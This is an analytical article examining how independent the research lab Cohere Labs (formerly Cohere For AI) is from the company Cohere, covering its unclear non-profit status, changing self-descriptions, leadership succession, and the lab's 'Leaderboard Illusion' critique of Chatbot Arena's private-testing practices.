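The grant rules let Cohere see some outsiders' findings early, but the lab's own researchers depend on the company far more than any grantee does. VentureBeat's *Google Brain alum to helm new nonprofit AI research lab* reported in 2022 that the lab was "structured as a nonprofit", but didn't explain what its "distinct separation" from Cohere consisted of. In its launch release, Cohere For AI didn't mention a separation or name a board, budget or legal entity. It sent job applicants to Cohere's recruitment page and journalists to Cohere's press address.

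### What "non-profit" guarantees

A non-profit can't distribute profits to its owners or members. It can still run a surplus, charge for services and pay high salaries, as long as the money serves its purposes. The ban on distributing profits makes little difference to a lab that gives away its courses and papers and has no profits.

The lab's independence depends more on who appoints its directors, sets its budget and employs its researchers than on its non-profit status, which determines none of these. Under Canadian federal law, a company can be the only member of a not-for-profit corporation and so elect its whole board. A not-for-profit that raises little or no money from the public needs only one director, who can be an employee of the company that funds it.

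Becoming a registered charity is harder than setting up a non-profit corporation, which anyone can do by filing papers with the federal government or a province. A charity has to apply to the Canada Revenue Agency and show that its purposes are exclusively charitable, which can include advancing education. It can then give donors receipts that reduce their tax. It also files a yearly return, and the agency publishes most of it, including the directors' names and the main figures for income and spending. In the United States, most tax-exempt organisations file a similar public return, Form 990. An outsider could see from either return who governed the lab and how much money it had.

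Several websites suggest that such records might exist. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Cohere*, a University of Edinburgh page about one of its partners, calls Cohere For AI "a registered non-profit" that the company established. But the text switches from "their mission" to "our mission", so Cohere probably supplied it. The World Economic Forum's *Confused about AI?*, a guide to podcasts, uses almost the same phrase but seems to apply it to Cohere itself, which is a for-profit company. Idealist's *Cohere For AI*, a non-profit directory entry, places the lab in Toronto but gives no registration number, directors or accounts.

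Web searches turn up no entry for the lab in the Canadian corporate or charity registers or in the US tax register. This is weak evidence that the lab is unregistered, because search engines miss many register entries and it could have registered under a different name. Its legal form is unconfirmed. The lab may be a separate corporation with its own directors, or "non-profit" may only mean that this part of Cohere has nothing to sell. The lab could clear this up by publishing a registration number.

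### How the lab's description changed

At its launch the lab was a "non-profit research lab and community", and three months later Kahn called it "affiliated with" Cohere. When Cohere advertised the 2025 Scholars Program, it described the lab as "the dedicated research arm of Cohere", which sounds more like a department than an affiliate. The lab's new name in April 2025 kept "Cohere" but dropped "For AI", which came from FOR.ai.

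Cohere Labs still called itself a non-profit after it changed its name. In April 2025 *Exploring the unknown, together*, its profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, began by describing the lab as "Cohere's non-profit research lab". By September 2026 Cohere Labs had deleted "non-profit" but kept the rest of the sentence. In June 2026 the label was missing from the lab's grants page, *Catalyst Grant Program*, but still appeared on its Scholars page. In August Cohere called the lab "our open science initiative" in a history of the company and "Cohere's ML research lab" in the menu above it. The menu wording was the same on 4 December.

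None of this establishes a legal change. Two pages from the same month are inconsistent, as one would expect if different people updated the website at different times. But the new wording suggests that Cohere no longer sees much need to present the lab as separate.

The models and papers the lab publishes are better evidence of how close it and Cohere have become. By September 2026 its Hugging Face account was offering North Small Translate, a translation model that Cohere lists among its commercial products, and North Mini Code, a programming model. Both carry the name of Cohere's main platform, North. Cohere Labs' *Research Papers* lists papers by the lab's team and by Cohere's technical staff together, so readers have to check who wrote each paper to know what the lab itself produced.

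### Hooker's departure and the succession

By July 2024 the Carnegie Council was listing Hooker as both vice president of research at Cohere and head of the lab. Her dual role probably helped the lab get computing power and access to Cohere's models. But it is hard to reconcile with a distinct separation between the lab and the company, because she would have had responsibilities to both if their interests ever conflicted.

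On 11 August 2025 she announced that she would leave the following month (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*). Three days later Cohere named Pineau its first chief AI officer. Pineau, a Montreal computer scientist, had led Meta's Fundamental AI Research labs. At Cohere she would lead the research behind the company's technology, advise on products and oversee Cohere Labs.

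Hooker stayed through September to handle applications to the Scholars Program. BetaKit reported in *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* that her successor, Fadaee, was a staff research scientist at the lab. Fadaee had joined Cohere in early 2023 from Zeta Alpha, a Dutch AI startup, and had worked under Hooker. She still appears to be in charge. BetaKit asked Cohere about its plans for the lab but had received no reply by publication.

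It isn't clear that Hooker's departure had anything to do with the lab's independence. Cohere's president was leaving at about the same time, and the company was replacing its chief technology officer. In October, Hooker and Sudip Roy, Cohere's former senior director of inference (running trained models), launched a San Francisco company called Adaption Labs. It aims to make AI systems that are cheaper to run and adapt as people use them, according to *Former Cohere executives launch startup Adaption Labs* (Hemmadi, 2025). Efficiency was one of the two research topics Hooker had named at the lab's launch in 2022.

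Fadaee's promotion kept the lab under someone who knew its work. Pineau's role is probably the bigger change, because the executive who oversees the lab is now also responsible for the research behind Cohere's products. When the two compete for people or computing, she has to choose between them. Her years at Meta's research labs may make her sympathetic to open research, but any benefit to the lab depends on her personally and on her staying at Cohere.

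### A test case: *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Without the lab's accounts or the names of its directors, the best way to judge its independence is to look at research in which Cohere had something at stake. In April 2025 the lab published a long critique of Chatbot Arena, then the most influential public ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the organisation that runs it, converts the votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. On the scale it uses, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores, R:

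P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should therefore win about 64% of the votes that don't end in a tie.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and make only the best one public. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

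This inflates scores even if nobody cheats. Every score contains some random error, and the highest of many scores probably belongs to a version that was lucky as well as good. If 27 versions were equally good and the typical error was 10 points, the top one would score about 20 points too high on average.

The large companies also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. More data is an advantage because companies can train on users' requests. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar requests. The team also found that LMArena had quietly withdrawn 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Nearly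 two thirds of the 205 were open-weight or open-source.

Cohere had an interest in these findings. Its models were in the ranking, and the companies that Singh and colleagues named as the main beneficiaries of private testing (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon) were all competitors. Seven of the 13 authors worked at the lab, including Hooker and Fadaee, and an eighth worked at Cohere. The other five came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, which also had models on the site.

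The authors disclosed that some of them had submitted models to the Arena, including Cohere's Command models and the lab's Aya models. They became suspicious when one of these, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear less often than proprietary models, and they raised this with the organisers in November 2024. They later entered private versions to measure the advantage this gave, and stated that Cohere had never done so before. Their ties to Cohere also helped the research, since some of the data came from the company.

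In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected several of the paper's claims. It wrote that any company could test as many versions as LMArena's systems had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. These presumably included the versions that Singh and colleagues entered for their experiment. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy was not very clear.

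On some points the two sides disagree less than it seems. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open-source models and said that open models made up 40.9%. But the paper's figure, 8.9% in the published text, covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the share is 38.6%.

LMArena also disputed the finding that the same model could get two different scores, arguing that the scores, 1069 and 1054, were within each other's margins of error. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can keep the 1069 and discard the 1054 benefits from that margin of error.

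LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. It calculates that a company that tests 50 versions gains only about 11 points once the model has 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Eleven points is worth less than two percentage points in expected wins. LMArena is also right that ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, can't show how much a model would gain on the Arena. Still, companies advertise their scores at launch, before most of the new votes arrive. LMArena partly conceded this by promising that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

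Outsiders took the criticism seriously. Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog on AI, was disappointed that LMArena did not address picking the best score in its first replies on social media. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* later in 2025. The conference paper's abstract no longer names Meta and attributes the 27 private versions to "one provider".

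The study's main criticism holds up, and its proposed remedies would apply to Cohere too. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. The study shows that the lab was willing to publicly criticize much larger companies. It is weaker evidence of independence from Cohere, which stood to gain from a ranking that treated its models more fairly. Cohere was still promoting the study in its website menu in July 2026. A harder test of the lab's independence would be publishing a study that drove away Cohere's customers, such as one showing that Cohere's main commercial model was less safe than a rival's.

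### The comparison with OpenAI

Kahn's 2022 comparison of the lab with OpenAI, which also began as a non-profit, is partly right. Both organisations promised open research in a field where experiments need expensive computing, and both later became less open, though the lab has gone no further than barring commercial use of some Aya models. The lab has maintained its volunteer community for more than four years, whereas OpenAI held its "unconference" once.

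OpenAI and Cohere differ most in structure. OpenAI's non-profit came first, and in 2019 it created a business it controlled to raise money for computing. According to Kahn, investors could earn up to 100 times their initial funding. Cohere was a business for nearly three years before it launched the lab, and it can raise money from investors directly, so it has no reason to turn the lab into a company. The more likely risk is that Cohere gradually absorbs the lab, giving its researchers more product work and less time for their own questions.

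Outsiders would also find this harder to notice or prevent. OpenAI's non-profit had a known board, filed public tax returns, and had to negotiate with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure the business in 2025. Even so, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, staff and investors objected and he returned within days. Cohere's lab has no publicly known board, and the company could probably end the lab's funding without asking anyone outside the company.
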